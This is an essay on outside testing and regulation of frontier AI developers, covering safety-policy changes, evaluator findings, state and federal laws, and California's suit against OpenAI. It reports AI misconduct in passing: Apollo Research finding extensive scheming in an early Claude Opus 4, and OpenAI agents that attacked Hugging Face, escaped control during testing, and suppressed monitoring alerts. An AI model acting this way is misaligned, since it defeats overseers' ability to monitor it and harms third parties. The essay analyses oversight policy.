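Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development of a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Transformer and others reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. That could well be true. But the old promise depended only on Anthropic's models and safeguards, while the new policy also depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, which outsiders can't easily judge because any company's strongest models may be unreleased.

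Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Under this approach, no developer has to stop as long as the others continue.

Anthropic at least made the change openly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change reflects new knowledge or commercial pressure. Companies also leave themselves room to change course without breaking a promise. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pauses, and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

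A critic could argue that the new policy also conflicts with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't reduce to an acceptable level. But Anthropic decides what level is acceptable. The Seoul text doesn't specify who would judge whether the promise had been broken, and it includes no penalty for breaking it.

The same is true when a company does less than it promised, as OpenAI did when its pilots gave evaluators less access than its chief executive had pledged. Critics can point this out, and some customers or employees may leave. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise was specific enough for the company to have broken it.

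### When outside findings change a decision

It is hard to find a clear public case of a developer cancelling a launch because of an outside evaluator's finding. In the well-documented cases, developers mostly improved their tests and revised their reports. METR's review of gpt-oss led OpenAI to change its worst-case experiment, and both organisations published which recommendations OpenAI had adopted. METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to investigate and correct its sabotage report. OpenAI still released gpt-oss, and the models in Anthropic's report were already on sale.

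In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed.

This case shows that an evaluator can give a developer very unwelcome advice and that the developer may publish it. It doesn't show that Apollo changed the outcome, because Anthropic's own staff had also found problems with early versions and might have fixed them anyway. The system card didn't report a second Apollo assessment of the version customers received.

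For many other changes, the public must rely mainly on what the developer says. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after more than a dozen reports from AISI, the British institute. Anthropic says a jailbreak found by government testers led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. These claims are plausible, and a company that invented them would risk being contradicted by the institutes.

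A convincing record of outside testers' influence would include dates. Suppose a developer planned to launch its chatbot on 3 March. On 27 February an outside chemist found that the chatbot would correct flawed instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The developer postponed the launch, changed the filter, had the chemist test it again, and launched on 20 March. The developer could publish these events, and the chemist could confirm them, without revealing the prompts. Some launches may have gone like this without the public knowing, because contracts usually make findings about unreleased models confidential. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that outsiders have no influence.

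### What the laws require

Several governments now have laws on the most advanced models, but most of these require developers to describe their outside testing, not to commission it.

| Law | Who must do what, and when | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Those that sign the Code must use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. | Signing the Code, and choosing the evaluator |
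| California SB 53 | Since January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and say how far outsiders took part in assessing catastrophic risks. | Using outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. | Using outside evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits begin in 2028. | Deeper access than an audit needs |

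Under the EU Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could matter a lot. For testing after release, signatories agree to give some outside researchers free access to their models and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers requested in 2024. Developers that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

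California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It lets the state enforce a company's own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to have outsiders test every new model could be fined for skipping one.

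But each developer writes its own framework and may change its promises if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a promise can therefore often rewrite it first. A promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate" would also be very hard to break. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In 2026, California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which concern the people who do the checking. AB 1405 creates the state's registry of AI auditors, which may help developers find a competent auditor but doesn't require them to hire one. SB 813 grew out of the proposal for independent verification organisations and, as introduced, let developers decide whether to seek certification from one.

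Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, but the audit's value will depend on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could give a clean report to a company whose framework commits it to almost nothing.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a national version of these rules, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would make audits compulsory across the United States. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and would give the larger ones more duties.

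Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that developers would have to publish details of their models, plan for severe risks, disclose safety incidents and let independent verification organisations review their work. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the reviewer would judge whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at "acceptable levels". Someone would first have to define "acceptable", which companies have so far done badly. All 12 in the study of safety frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

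OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. The company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. Its support is some evidence that developers can tolerate compulsory audits, though a large developer also benefits when its rivals face the same costs.

The main dispute has been over state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte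 had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The bill was still far from becoming law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate, but a Republican president could veto the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts more pressure for rules on advanced models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

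### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claimed that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. He also claimed that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

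California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI companies that the state is suing would pay only $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The orders the state is seeking could matter more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), they would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

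OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major developer has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports published since the attack as evidence that OpenAI was taking it seriously (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta's account of OpenAI's culture remains an allegation.

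The case shows how much more a government can learn than outside researchers who rely on companies' cooperation. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In May, METR, which depended on what the companies agreed to share, had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against people's intentions across four companies. The two counts are probably based on different definitions and periods, so they don't prove that anyone hid incidents from METR.

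A scorecard can leave out how well a company runs its tests. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, with full marks for red teaming. The researchers had measured whether OpenAI used red teamers, not whether it could contain its own models. California sued the company over how it ran its tests less than two years after the study's evidence ends.

The suit may also make companies more cautious about what they disclose. The complaint cites the figure of about 700 attacking agents, which outside investigators had published in August with OpenAI's cooperation. It also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that the safest response to an incident is to let in no outside investigators and publish as little as possible.

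### Should outside testing be voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they produced detailed evidence while lawmakers were still debating. METR examined four companies' internal models in early 2026, and investigators were reading transcripts at OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to what its own risk staff have. A company is more likely to open its records to people it trusts than to an official who might use them in court.

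Voluntary testing also lets evaluators find out which methods work before a law requires one. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to test each model with a standard set of questions before launch. That test would have missed the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, and developers might have spent their time passing it instead of looking for new problems.

Developers can withdraw outside researchers' access whenever they like, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to offer it. OpenAI and Anthropic receive much of the criticism about outside testing partly because they have let outsiders see enough to criticise. Voluntary arrangements do little about a company that never invites outside testers. After three years of public commitments, it is harder to argue that everyone needs more time to learn before any rules can begin. A law can require outside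 examination and let a regulator set and update the methods.

The best argument for compulsory oversight is that it can stop developers from choosing their own examiners and attach consequences to a bad result. If a regulator assigned the chemist who tests a chatbot, the developer couldn't replace her with someone more lenient. If the developer couldn't sell the chatbot until it had fixed the flaw she found, her report would matter even if nobody outside the company read it. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in".

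Defenders of voluntary arrangements can reply that most current laws do neither of these things. Under the EU Code the developer still picks its evaluators, and under SB 53 it doesn't need to have any. Compulsory audits could also turn into paperwork. An auditor with a legal checklist might never ask the odd question that made Anthropic re-examine its training. Some critics worry that Congress will set weak rules and prevent states from improving them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

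These are good objections to weak laws, but they don't show that voluntary testing is enough. A law could require a basic examination by someone the developer didn't choose, and companies could still offer evaluators deeper access than the law demands. The hardest part would be keeping that extra access useful. An engineer may tell METR very little if anything she says could appear in a state complaint against her company, but if none of it can ever reach a regulator, METR may learn about a serious danger that nobody has the power to stop.
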